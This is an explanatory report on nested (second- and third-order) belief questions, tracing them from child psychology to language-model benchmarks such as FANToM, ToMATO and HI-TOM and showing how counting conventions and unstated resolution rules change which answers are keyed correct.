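# Second- and third-order belief questions about conversations: how language models score, and how the rules for the correct answer change the score

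## What a nested belief question asks

A nested belief question asks what one person thinks another person believes. Knowing the facts isn't enough to answer it, because either person may be wrong or uninformed. Developmental psychologists have asked children such questions since the 1980s to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to people and to reason about them. Researchers now ask the same kind of question of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually give the model a story or a conversation transcript, then ask about the people in it.

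### A rehearsal that changes rooms

Four friends, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, are planning a choir rehearsal. Carla says, "Tomorrow in the library, then," and the other three agree aloud. Ann leaves to catch her train. Ben goes to the kitchen to make tea. Carla looks at her phone and says, "The library's shut tomorrow. We'll have to use the gym." Dev says, "The gym's fine." Ben hears both remarks through the kitchen door, but Carla and Dev don't realise he heard. Then the kettle boils, and he misses Carla's next remark, "Six o'clock start." He comes back with the tea, and nobody mentions the rehearsal again.

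"Where does Ann think the rehearsal is?" is a first-order question because it involves only one belief, Ann's. The correct answer is the library, because Ann heard Carla say the rehearsal was there and left before the change.

Where does Carla think Ben believes it is? Ben now expects the gym, but as far as Carla knows, the last thing he heard was the agreement on the library, so the answer is again the library. This is a second-order question because it involves two beliefs, Carla's and Ben's.

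A third-order question adds one more person: where does Carla think Ben thinks Dev believes the rehearsal is? It helps to start with Dev, who believes it is in the gym and said so. Ben overheard him, so Ben thinks Dev believes it is in the gym. Carla doesn't know that Ben overheard this. As far as she knows, Ben last heard Dev agree to the library, so she thinks Ben thinks Dev still believes it is in the library.

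These answers assume that nobody texted Ann on the train and that Ben took what he overheard seriously. A tester has to set assumptions like these before the questions have correct answers.

The *order* of a question is the number of nested beliefs it names, not counting the belief of whoever answers it. The *belief chain* lists the people who hold those beliefs, outermost first. In the last question, the chain is Carla, Ben, Dev. Changing the sequence can change the answer. If we swap the first two names, the question becomes where Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev believes the rehearsal is, and the answer changes to the gym, because Ben knows that Carla was there when Dev agreed to it.

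Ann has a *false belief* about the room, meaning a belief that differs from the facts. She is in *ignorance* of the start time, meaning she has no belief about it, because nobody had mentioned a time before she left. Someone with a false belief normally thinks that they know. If a friend on the train asked, Ann would say that she knew where the rehearsal was but not when it started. *Mental files theory of mind* reports an experiment that tested children on this. Max puts a marble in one box and leaves, and the experimenter moves it to another. The children had to predict what Max would say if asked where the marble was, and then what he would say if asked whether he knew where it was. Of 129 children, 70 got the first kind of question right in at least one of two stories but got the second kind wrong in both.

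A second-order question can concern any of these conditions. Carla's belief that Ben expects the library is false, because he expects the gym. Her belief that Ann expects the library is true, although Ann is wrong about the room. She also thinks Ben doesn't know the start time, which is true because of the kettle.

### Where the questions come from

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first-order version in a 1983 study, whose abstract appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Children watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it move to another while the character was away. They had to show where the character would look on his return. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Two years later Perner and Wimmer tested second-order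 questions, which ask what one person thinks another believes. *「心の理論」の二次的信念に関わる再帰的な心的状態の理解とその機能*, Hayashi's Japanese review of the field, gives their story in full. John and Mary meet an ice-cream man in the park, and he promises Mary, who has to go home for money, that he will stay there all afternoon. After she leaves, he tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John does not find out. Later Mary's mother tells John that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream. The children are asked where John thinks she has gone, and the correct answer is the park. The van is at the church, and both John and Mary know it, so a respondent who reports the van's location, or either character's belief about it, will answer "church". In the condition with the best results, 66% of six-year-olds and 94% of nine-year-olds answered correctly.

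Researchers disagree about why children pass second-order belief questions years later than first-order ones. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) describes two camps. One holds that children must acquire a new concept, that beliefs can be about beliefs. The other holds that the stories are longer and harder to keep in mind. Sullivan, Zaitchik and Tager-Flusberg gave the second camp its best evidence in 1994, when they shortened the story, removed characters and added reminders, and found that much younger children passed. Hayashi accepts that these changes helped but thinks a gap of one or two years remains, and attributes that gap to the new concept.

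Questions of the same order also differ in difficulty. Psychologists call it "second-order ignorance" when one person does not know what another knows, as when Carla does not know that Ben has heard about the gym. According to Hayashi, children grasp this earlier than second-order false belief, probably because they can answer "no" to "Does Carla know that Ben knows?" without working out what Carla believes instead. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) told 59 children aged five to eight second-order stories in which the belief was either true or false. The children did better with true beliefs, and every age group scored below chance on the false ones. A second-order score therefore depends partly on which kinds of questions it includes.

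### Two ways of counting

Researchers disagree on where to start counting orders of belief. Perner and Wimmer counted only the beliefs that the respondent attributes to other people, so stating a plain fact is order zero. In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Dennett counted the respondent's own mental state as the first order. Hayashi notes that order *n* for Perner and Wimmer is order *n* + 1 for Dennett.

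Both conventions are still in use. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) give "I think you believe that she knows" as a third-order statement. Bianco and colleagues give a sentence of the same form, "I think that you think that he/she thinks", as an example of second-order reasoning.

The difference can distort comparisons between papers. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) found that adults' errors rose steeply at level 5. Van Duijn, in *The lazy mindreader* (2016), puts the same rise at level 6 because he counts the participant, so "Sam wanted to buy a stamp" is level 2. A reader who missed his footnote might conclude that the human limit had changed. Specialists also make mistakes when converting between the two counts. The test in *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has questions from order 0 to order 4, not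 counting the respondent. Street and colleagues describe those orders as equivalent to their own orders 2 to 5, which cannot be right because the test has five orders and 2 to 5 covers only four. Adding one to each order, to count the respondent, gives 1 to 5.

It is less obvious whether the outermost person counts toward the order. Suppose David thinks, "Jack believes that Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table." *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* calls this second-order reasoning, because David is the one doing it. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) also leave the thinker out of the count in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. But if a tester asks a model what David thinks Jack believes Jessica knows, David is one of the people in the question, so the question is third-order.

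From here on, this report counts order as He and colleagues do, leaving out the respondent. In papers that count the respondent, the same question is one order higher.

| Question | Respondent left out (the count used here) | Respondent counted |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the rehearsal? | 0 | 1 |
| Where does Ann think it is? | 1 | 2 |
| Where does Carla think Ben believes it is? | 2 | 3 |
| Where does Carla think Ben thinks Dev believes it is? | 3 | 4 |

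Some questions ask about an action that depends on an unstated belief. "Where does John think Mary will go to buy ice cream?" contains the word "think" only once, but it is second-order because where Mary goes depends on where she believes the ice-cream truck is. Blackburn and colleagues quote it alongside the more explicit wording, "Where does John think that Mary thinks the ice-cream truck is?"

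### What a valid question requires

A correct answer shows little if the respondent could have reached it without considering anyone's beliefs. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests for people and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state. Researchers have since applied two conditions from their work to tests of language models, including *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), which uses conversations.

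The *non-merging* condition requires the respondent's own view to differ from the character's. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a television remote. If you and I both believe that the remote is on the sofa, and you say that I believe it is there, nobody can tell whether you consulted my belief or your own. Higher-order questions can have the same problem. A respondent can correctly answer the second-order question "Where does Ben think Dev believes the rehearsal is?" by naming the actual room, without considering what either man believes. The problem does not arise if the character has a false belief or does not know something the respondent knows. For example, a respondent who has read that the rehearsal starts at six must still answer that Ann does not know when it starts.

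In a nested question, the beliefs in the chain must also differ from one another. Carla thinks Ann expects the library, and Ann does expect it, so a respondent could ignore Carla and still be right. The two answers differ only when the outer person is mistaken about the inner one, as Carla is about Ben. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, also made the wrong answers informative. In their story, Murat puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, without noticing that he is watching through the window. Children are asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is the drawer. A child who says "toy box" might be reporting Murat's belief or the chocolate's location. To distinguish the two, the story has the children's mother move the chocolate to the TV stand while both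 are out. A child who reports the chocolate's location will now say "TV stand", while one who considers only Murat's belief will say "toy box". Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Most of the wrong answers (65%) were "toy box", and 29% were "TV stand".

The other condition, *mentalizing*, requires that no simpler process could explain success. In Kim and colleagues' example, someone who recognises joy from laughter may only be distinguishing one sight from another. A game that Flavell and colleagues ran in the 1960s, which Hayashi describes, shows how easily a nested task can fail this condition. A child sits opposite an opponent with two cups between them, one hiding five cents and the other ten. The child secretly empties one cup, and the opponent then lifts one and keeps whatever is there. A child who expects the opponent to go for the larger sum removes the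 ten cents. A child who expects the opponent to suspect this removes the five. A child who expects the opponent to foresee that too removes the ten again. The simplest and the most elaborate reasoning produce the same move, so the move does not show which the child used.

The rehearsal example has a similar flaw. The answer to all three opening questions is "library", which is also the first room mentioned, so a program that always named the first room would get full marks. A tester would need to add questions whose answer is "gym", such as "Where does Ben think Carla believes the rehearsal is?"

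A language model that answers such questions receives the whole transcript, which makes it, as Kim and colleagues put it, an omniscient observer. Each of the four friends has only part of the information. Ann missed everything after she left, Carla and Dev do not know that Ben was listening, and Ben did not catch the start time. The difference is convenient for a tester, because whenever a participant misses a fact, the model has information that the participant lacks. It also leads to the characteristic mistake of crediting a person in the conversation with something that only the reader knows. In one of the conversations that Kim and colleagues wrote, Kailey goes for coffee while the others discuss Linda's dog, a golden retriever, so she does not know its breed. A model makes this mistake if it answers "golden retriever" when asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is.

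Adults make this mistake too. In *Children's Application of Theory of Mind in Reasoning and Language*, Flobbe, Verbrugge and colleagues describe an experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr in which a speaker used a word that fitted two objects, one of them hidden from the speaker. The listeners could tell that the speaker did not know about the hidden object, but they often acted as though the speaker meant that one.

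## Building a conversation whose participants know different things

A tester first needs a conversation in which some participants have heard less than others or have misread one another. In FANToM, a test by Kim and colleagues, participants leave the conversation and come back. Each step in building the test affects what its questions can measure.

### Leaving for coffee

In early trials, Kim and colleagues found that language models were poor at writing belief questions and answers directly from a conversation, so they split the job into smaller ones. They started with a topic, such as pets, and several subtopics, such as breed and favourite food. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote small talk between two or three characters who had just met at a social event. At each change of subtopic, characters chosen at random left or joined, with up to five talking at once. Anyone leaving had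 one of 64 ready-made reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter, and characters had to announce when they left or returned. Kim and colleagues also instructed InstructGPT not to mention details of the earlier conversation when someone returned, because the others might tell that person what they had missed and remove the difference in knowledge.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the questions and answers. They gave it the conversation from before and after a participant's return and asked it to summarize the information that had come up before the return but not after it. GPT-4 used this summary to write three factual questions, such as "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" It then answered each question twice, once using the conversation that the absent person had missed and once using only the conversation that person took part in. For Kailey, who was out getting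 coffee, the *full answer* is that Linda has a golden retriever, and the *limited answer* is that there is no information about the breed.

Finally, GPT-4 reworded the factual question to ask what Kailey believes, and turned both answers into statements about her belief. The statement based on the limited answer is correct. Kim and colleagues designed the wrong statement to share more words with the transcript, so a model that copies the most relevant sentence will get the question wrong. They also added questions about who can answer the factual question and who knows the information.

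| Type | Wording in the dog example | Forms | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free answer; choice of two statements | She does not know the breed |
| Who can answer | Who knows the correct answer to this question? (The model sees only the factual question.) | List of names; yes or no for each person | Linda, David and Sally |
| Who knows this | Who knows about this information? (The model also sees the full answer.) | List of names; yes or no for each person | Linda, David and Sally |

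A participant who misses part of a conversation sometimes forms a false belief instead of having no belief. In a conversation about exercise, Anna says while Gina is away that she kept going by remembering why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna says that upbeat songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina falsely believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. Gina never states this belief, and GPT-4 inferred it from the part of the conversation that Gina heard.

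FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions, but few of the questions could be second-order. More than half are first-order, asking for a yes or no on whether one named person knows something. Only the belief questions can name a second believer. These come in two formats with 1,415 questions each, together about 27% of the total, and many of them are first-order too. Kim and colleagues' released version also includes a control task of conversations in which nobody misses the information.

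### Adding a second person to the question

Kim and colleagues divide their second-order questions into two types. In a *cyclic* question, the fact is about the first person in the chain of beliefs: "What does Linda think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" In an *acyclic* question, it is about a third person: "What does David think about Kailey's belief on the breed of Linda's dog?" They point out that acyclic questions involve tracking more characters.

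Both belief chains have two people, though: Linda and Kailey in one, David and Kailey in the other. Linda's ownership of the dog does not add a belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "cyclic" differently, for a chain that returns to an earlier person, as in "What does Ann believe Ben believes Ann believes?" Such a question is at least third-order.

The answer to both dog questions is that Kailey does not know the breed, since Linda and David were both there when she left. The first-order question about Kailey has the same answer because of the way Kim and colleagues built the answer key. Each factual question has two possible answers, and the difference between them is what Kailey heard. No step in building the key involves working out what David has noticed about Kailey, so a model could ignore David and still be right.

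### Hiding thoughts instead of people

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, in *ToMATO* (2025), kept both participants present throughout and hid each one's thoughts from the other. Two copies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, each played a character with a goal and a personality. The scenarios came from SOTOPIA, an earlier collection of role-play situations. Each copy had to write a short thought in brackets before every line of dialogue. One character's thoughts opened with words such as "I think" or "I feel", and the other's with "I think that he thinks" or "I think that she feels". Software deleted the bracketed thought before passing the line to the other copy. Neither copy received the other's goal or personality.

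Each line of dialogue then supplied a question, with the deleted thought as the correct answer. In a sample from the appendix of *ToMATO* (2025), Liam offers to look over the finances of his friend Ethan, whose restaurant is struggling. Ethan says he appreciates it but doesn't want to be a burden. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels at that moment. The correct answer is that Liam feels a mix of concern and annoyance that Ethan didn't come to him sooner, because the copy playing Ethan had written that thought. The wrong options are thoughts the same copy wrote at other turns, so they match the correct answer in style.

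With this method, a tester can ask second-order questions about any line without arranging for anyone to miss anything, and misunderstandings arise without a script. The method also works for intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. Shinoda and colleagues had annotators compare one character's thought with what the partner believed about it. The annotators found a false belief in 51% of cases when the copies could see neither each other's thoughts nor instructions, and in 30.5% when they could see both. The finished test has 753 conversations and about 5,400 questions. Of these, 2,725 are second-order, and 806 of those involve a false belief.

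The weakness is that a character's thought may not show in the conversation. A reader can check a FANToM answer by noting who was present when Linda described her dog, but can't check Ethan's thought that way. A reader might reasonably choose one of the wrong options, that Liam is concerned, wants to help and is a little worried about getting involved. Shinoda and colleagues therefore kept a question only if both a majority of annotators and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged it valid. They kept fewer than half of the 11,200 candidates.

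In a later test, from *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026), two models again write down their thoughts as they talk, but a plan made beforehand sets the turns at which beliefs change. For example, a character might receive a correction at turn 4. The tester therefore knows in advance which turns to ask about.

### Transcript or story

Earlier tests of language models mostly used short narrated stories. Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, objects that narrators often reveal the answer, for instance by saying that Carlos did not see someone move the apple. Kim also thinks the famous stories from psychology were probably in the models' training data. A newly generated conversation avoids the second problem but only partly avoids the first. A character who says "Hey, I'm back!" marks an absence about as plainly as a narrator would, and Kim and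 colleagues required their characters to say such things.

A transcript contains only what people say aloud. Ben said nothing when he overheard the change of room through the kitchen door, so a bare transcript of the rehearsal conversation would not show that he knew about it. You et al. solve this by adding stage directions to their scripts. They wrote each of 100 interactions as both a prose story and a script, with the same questions and answers, so a tester can compare the two formats.

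A lie also gives people different beliefs, and both people can be present throughout the conversation because the liar knows something that the target does not. *TactfulToM* (2025) has questions about white lies, including what the liar believes about the target's belief. Its answer options also distinguish "X thinks Y is unaware of it", which gives X a belief about Y, from the easily confused "X is unaware that Y thinks it", which means that X lacks one.

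The length of the conversation also affects scores. FANToM has a short form, which contains only the stretch in which someone left and returned and averages about 14 turns, and a full form, which contains all the subtopics and averages about 25. Models do better on the short form, which tests belief tracking with little searching. The full form is closer to real use, but a model may fail on it only because it didn't find the right passage. Its answer key could also be wrong in places, because GPT-4 looked for missed information by comparing the talk before a return with the talk just after it. If the dog came up again two subtopics later, Kailey would learn the breed and the keyed answer would no longer be correct.

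### Generated, handwritten or recorded

Generating text with language models makes it practical to produce hundreds of conversations, but the text contains slips. Kim and colleagues' instructions described every arriving character as coming back, so in one of their samples Alec says "I'm back" in a transcript where he has not appeared before. The models used to write the tests were also evaluated on them. Kim and colleagues included InstructGPT and GPT-4 among the models they tested, and Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Llama models with others on their test is unfair.

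FANToM's characters are strangers making small talk. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation, since friends and coworkers reason about each other differently. But strangers have no shared history, so a reader can work out what they know about each other from the transcript alone, which helps with the answer key.

Writing by hand gives the tester more control but produces less material. Street and colleagues used a test with seven handwritten stories and 70 statements about mental states. Writing by hand also doesn't guarantee good questions. You and colleagues examined the test's 21 true statements with at least three nested mental states and found that the story states the nested mental state outright for 10 of them.

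Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, argue that invented dialogue cannot establish what models can do. They used recorded phone calls in which annotators had marked, turn by turn, what each speaker believed and which beliefs each took to be shared. In one call, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B answers that she is. Before B replies, only she knows whether she is smoking. Afterwards they both know, and each knows that the other knows.

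Most cases were less useful because both speakers believed the statement and took it to be shared, so Soubki and colleagues kept only a tenth of those. They still obtained 7,374 yes-or-no questions, up to third order, but from only four calls. With two speakers, a third-order question also has to return to the person it started with, as in what A thinks B thinks A believes.

### Why a third-order question needs more than one absence

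Suppose Linda, David and Sally all saw Kailey leave before Linda described her dog. The third-order question "What does Sally think David thinks Kailey believes about the breed?" then has the same answer as the first-order question "What does Kailey believe about the breed?"

Having more people leave does not necessarily help. He et al. noted that earlier story-writing programs gave too little information for higher-order questions. In their own stories, five characters enter a room and leave one at a time, and each can move an object before leaving. In one story, Emma moves a pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin leave next. Aiden then moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella moves it again.

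These characters end up with different beliefs, but the nested questions are still easy to shorten. The answer to "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Emma believes the pear is?" is the suitcase, where Emma last saw it. Reversing the chain to ask where Emma thinks Aiden thinks Isabella believes it is gives the same answer, because Emma knows nothing of the later moves. As long as people only leave, and nobody guesses at moves they did not see, the answer is always the belief of whoever in the chain left first. He et al. break this pattern in some stories by having characters make public or private claims about the object afterwards.

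The tester needs someone to learn something while another person is away. In the dog example, suppose David now leaves, Kailey comes back, and Linda tells her the breed while Sally listens. Kailey knows the breed, but David thinks she doesn't. The second-order question about David and Kailey now has a different answer from the first-order question about Kailey, so a model can no longer answer both correctly while ignoring David.

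A model can still answer correctly without tracking Sally's beliefs, because she is right about what David thinks. Making her wrong takes a third absence. Sally leaves, David comes back, and Linda mentions that she has told Kailey about the dog. David now thinks Kailey knows the breed, but Sally missed this, so she thinks David still thinks Kailey doesn't know. The answer to "Does Sally think David thinks Kailey knows the breed?" is now no, while the answer to each shorter question is yes, because Kailey does know and both David and Sally think she does.

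You et al. set a stricter requirement, that a separate event must settle each successive belief in the chain. The dog example would fail because Sally learned the breed and saw David learn it from the same remark. To meet the requirement, they decide who witnesses what before writing any of the text. Their ten types of scenario include leaving and returning, joining late, being present without paying attention, watching in secret, and finding out only later that somebody else already knew.

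## Rules for deciding the correct answer

A transcript rarely contains enough information to answer a nested belief question. The answers about the rehearsal already relied on assumptions, such as that nobody texted Ann while she was on the train. These assumptions, called *resolution rules*, are easy to overlook because they usually match what a reader would assume. When they don't, a model can track everyone's beliefs sensibly and still be marked wrong.

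### Four common rules

Most tests use some version of the rules below.

| Rule | Assumption | Question it decides | Answer under the rule | Answer if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | People know what others said while they were present, and nothing else | Where does Ann think the rehearsal is? | Library | Gym, if Dev texted her |
| Persistence | A belief lasts until something changes it | Where does Ann think it is an hour later? | Library | She isn't sure, if she has begun to wonder |
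| Trust | A listener believes a speaker, perhaps only under certain conditions | Where does Ben think it is? | Gym | Library, if he thought Carla was joking |
| Awareness | People know who else was listening, unless that person was hidden from them | Where does Carla think Ben believes it is? | Library | Gym, if she spotted him |

The presence rule takes the least judgement to apply. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) labels each line of FANToM's short conversations with the characters who perceived it, assuming that a character perceives everything between joining and leaving. Two of its authors marked when characters joined and left, and they agreed in every case.

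But people can hear things from outside a room and miss things inside it. A prompt printed in *PICTURE* (2026) instructs a model to assume that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere. Under that rule, Ben, in the kitchen, would know nothing about the gym. In some stories by You and colleagues, a character is in the room but isn't paying attention, and so learns nothing. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a test about long videos, uses a wider rule that also counts characters as knowing what others have told them. Even with a fixed rule, someone has to judge what a character could perceive. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) traces one wrong answer to a model's mistaken judgement that a character called Leonardo could observe a branch falling.

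A rule may also require more than hearing something before it counts a person as knowing it. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reruns part of FANToM on recent models. In one conversation, Tatianna joins Cheyenne, Jada and Cash and describes how she uses her own hardships to help others. The post argues that GPT-5.5 was too cautious about Cash because it credited people only with what they had explicitly confirmed. Cash heard Jada congratulate Tatianna, which the post treats as sufficient, and under the presence rule it is. A reader who wants some sign that Cash was listening is applying a stricter rule, not losing track of who was there.

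You et al. state the persistence rule as "Beliefs persist until updated." Under this rule, Ann keeps expecting the library until she hears something new. The rule can attribute more confidence to people than they should have. In HI-TOM, anyone still in the room may move the object before leaving. If Emma leaves first and four people remain, she has good reason to be unsure where the pear is, but under the persistence rule she is still sure.

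The tester also has to decide what counts as new evidence. For example, if Ann's train passes the library and the windows are dark, the tester must decide whether she has learned that it's closed. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests this kind of judgement by asking a model whether something a character has just perceived is strong enough to change that character's mind. The scheme in You et al. leaves out beliefs inferred from indirect cues, uncertainty and partial trust.

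Testers can leave the trust rule unstated when nobody has a reason to lie. For example, Linda is describing her own dog, so the others believe her. Once characters lie, the tester has to decide whether the listener believes the lie and whether the liar thinks the listener believes it. Under the instructions for building *LF-VideoQA*'s record of beliefs, if a character lies to someone about themselves, the record should show that the liar thinks the other person now holds a "possibly-false belief".

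The awareness rule matters only for nested questions. We can work out what Carla and Ben each heard from who was present, but not what Carla thinks Ben heard. *TimeToM* (2024), a prompting method, finds the periods that both people experienced, then treats the nested question as a first-order question about the inner person, restricted to those periods. This works when everyone can see who comes and goes. It would fail for Ben, because he and Carla both heard the change of room. The method would count that as shared and wrongly conclude that Carla thinks Ben expects the gym.

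You et al. avoid this by recording who knows about whom. Carla and Dev form a group because the change of room is *common knowledge* between them, meaning each knows the other heard it, each knows the other knows this, and so on. An arrow runs from Ben to the group because he knows what they heard, but they don't know he heard it too. From this record, we can infer what Ben thinks Carla believes, but not what Carla thinks Ben believes. For that, we go back to the last moment she knew he was listening, when everyone agreed on the library.

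### A pear, five people and a false claim

HI-TOM is a good test case because He and colleagues wrote their rules down. A program builds each story from lists of rooms, objects, containers and characters. A story has one to three chapters, each a round of an object-finding game. After the characters leave the room, they may make claims about where objects are, either to everyone or privately to one person. Half of the stories have at least one chapter with claims. He and colleagues made the claims deceptive, so a model can't find every answer by looking up where the object started or ended. The program tracks beliefs at each order to produce the answers.

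One story, whose opening moves appeared in the previous section, runs as follows:

1. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella are in a workshop with a pear in a red treasure chest.
2. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte leaves next, then Benjamin.
3. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves.
4. Isabella moves it back to the red treasure chest and leaves.
5. Aiden publicly claims that the pear is now in a blue drawer.

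The original also has a few irrelevant lines, including a private remark from Emma to Isabella about a radish.

He and colleagues attach a note to every story, which the model sees. In plainer English, its four assumptions are:

1. Characters witness everything that happens in a room until they leave it.
2. A character can infer another's mental state only if the two have been in the same room or have interacted.
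3. Everyone tends to lie. What characters tell others doesn't change what they themselves believe. Characters tend to trust anyone who left the room later than they did, and everyone knows the order in which people left.
4. Characters who speak privately know that nobody else can hear them. They also know that anyone can hear a public claim.

The paper's main text includes one more assumption, that anyone who makes a claim thinks all the listeners believe it. This assumption isn't in the note.

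Where Charlotte thinks the pear is depends on whether she believed Aiden. She saw Emma put it in the suitcase and left before anyone moved it again. She also heard Aiden claim it was in the drawer, but her presence alone doesn't tell us whether she believed him. If we ignore the claim, she still thinks the pear is in the suitcase. Under the note's assumptions, the answer is the drawer. She knows Emma put the pear in the suitcase (first assumption), but she hears Aiden's claim (fourth) and trusts him because he left after her (third).

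Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is? He put it in the crate while she was in the room, and left before she moved it. If we ignore his claim, the answer is the crate. The note gives the same answer, because Isabella left after Aiden, and under the third assumption she has no reason to trust him. Aiden knows the order in which people left, so he can work out that his claim didn't change her mind. Under the speaker assumption, however, he thinks every listener believed him, so the answer is the drawer.

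Isabella thinks the pear is in the treasure chest, where she put it. Aiden is wrong about her belief whichever answer we choose, so this is a second-order false belief. But a model cannot determine which false belief the tester intends.

The same reasoning gives the other answers below.

| Question | Claims ignored | Note shown to the model | Note plus speaker assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Charlotte think the pear is? | Suitcase | Drawer | Drawer |
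| Where does Aiden think Charlotte thinks it is? | Suitcase | Drawer | Drawer |
| Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks it is? | Crate | Crate | Drawer |
| Where does Charlotte think Benjamin thinks it is? | Suitcase | Drawer | Drawer |
| Where does Emma think Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks it is? | Suitcase | Drawer | Drawer |

The speaker assumption and the note give the same answer about Charlotte because she left before Aiden, but different answers about Isabella because she left after him. The same conflict arises with any public claim unless the speaker was the last to leave. It occurs in a sample prompt in the paper's appendix, where Charlotte, who left before Noah and Hannah, makes a public claim about a carrot. If the answer program follows the main text, a model that applies the note carefully will get such questions wrong.

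The note has a second conflict, because everyone tends to lie, yet characters tend to trust whoever left later. He and colleagues justify this trust on the grounds that the later person may have more recent information. That makes Aiden better informed than Charlotte, but no more honest. If Charlotte knows that everyone tends to lie, she has a good reason to stick with the suitcase. The conflict goes away if only the model is supposed to know about the lying, but the note doesn't specify this.

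Under the note, characters also know things they couldn't know under the presence rule. Emma left first and couldn't have seen whether Benjamin left before Aiden, but under the third assumption she knows. First-order questions don't require this extra knowledge, because any listener either saw the speaker leave or left while the speaker was still there, and so knows which of them stayed longer. The extra knowledge matters when the question is about what one person thinks another person trusts.

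The assumptions in the note don't settle some questions, such as "Where does Charlotte think Isabella thinks the pear is?" When Charlotte left, Isabella had last seen the pear go into the suitcase, and Charlotte knows that Isabella has no reason to trust Aiden, which points to the suitcase. But Charlotte does trust Aiden. If she thinks he is reporting what he saw before he left, she would conclude that Isabella, who was in the room, saw it too, which points to the drawer. He and colleagues have no rule for what believing a claim implies about other witnesses.

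Some of the released answers contradict each other. He and colleagues published each question twice, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once without, and You and colleagues compared the copies. The keyed answers differed for 138 of the 600 questions. Of the 120 questions at each order, they differed for none at orders zero and one, 35 at second order, 48 at third and 55 at fourth. A change to the rule for when listeners trust a speaker would probably have altered some first-order answers too, so the cause is more likely a difference in how the program handled what characters know about each other, or an error in that part of the program.

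### One third-order answer, step by step

Consider the last question in the table: where does Emma think Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is? All five characters were in the workshop when Emma moved the pear to the suitcase, and they could see that the others were there. Before Aiden speaks, then, the answer is the suitcase. To get from there to the drawer, we need all of the following:

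1. Benjamin hears Aiden, because anyone can hear a public claim.
2. Benjamin believes him, because Aiden left after Benjamin and characters trust people who left later.
3. Charlotte knows that Benjamin heard, because characters know that public claims reach everyone.
4. Charlotte knows that Benjamin believed it. She left before both men, so she needs the assumption that everyone knows the order of leaving. She also needs to know that people trust whoever left later.
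5. Emma knows that Charlotte knows all this.
6. Nothing changes these beliefs afterwards. Emma's later remark is about a radish, so they persist.

The second assumption in the note allows the inferences about other people's minds, since all three characters had been in the same room.

The fifth step is the weak one. According to the note, everyone knows the order of leaving, but Emma must also know that *Charlotte* knows it. Both the order and the rule of trusting later leavers would have to be common knowledge. The note is addressed to the model, and nothing in it indicates that the characters know the rule. A strict reader could therefore stop at step four and conclude that Emma has no reason to change her mind about Charlotte, which would make the answer the suitcase.

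Reversing the chain to "Where does Benjamin think Charlotte thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" removes part of the problem. The answer under the note is again the drawer, but nobody needs special knowledge of who left when, because Charlotte saw Emma leave while Aiden was still in the room, and Benjamin was there with Charlotte at the time. The trust rule still has to be common knowledge. Two questions of the same order, about the same three people and with the same answer, can therefore depend on different assumptions.

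Questions about longer chains of belief require more of this shared knowledge, and a fourth-order question would require another layer. A model could answer such a question wrongly because it lost track of the characters or because it did not accept an assumption that the tester left unstated.

### FANToM's second-order questions

For FANToM, Kim and colleagues gave models no list of assumptions and human volunteers no extra instructions. But the correct answer is based on what the absent person heard, so the answer key for second-order questions depends on the assumption that the outer person knows exactly what the absent person missed.

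This is usually reasonable. In the dog example, Linda and David both saw Kailey leave, so both are right that she doesn't know the breed.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) presents the ice-cream story as an example of a second-order false belief. The child being tested also answers a control question, "does Mary know that the van is in the church?" Mary does know, but John thinks she doesn't.

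In the dog example, Kailey doesn't know the breed, and David correctly thinks she doesn't, so the answer to the first-order question is also the answer to the second-order question.

The false beliefs in FANToM are first-order. For example, Gina missed part of the conversation about exercise and wrongly believes that Anna kept herself going with upbeat songs. Sabrina was there throughout. If we asked what Sabrina thinks Gina believes, the answer by FANToM's method would be that she thinks Gina believes it was the songs, so Sabrina's belief about Gina would be correct.

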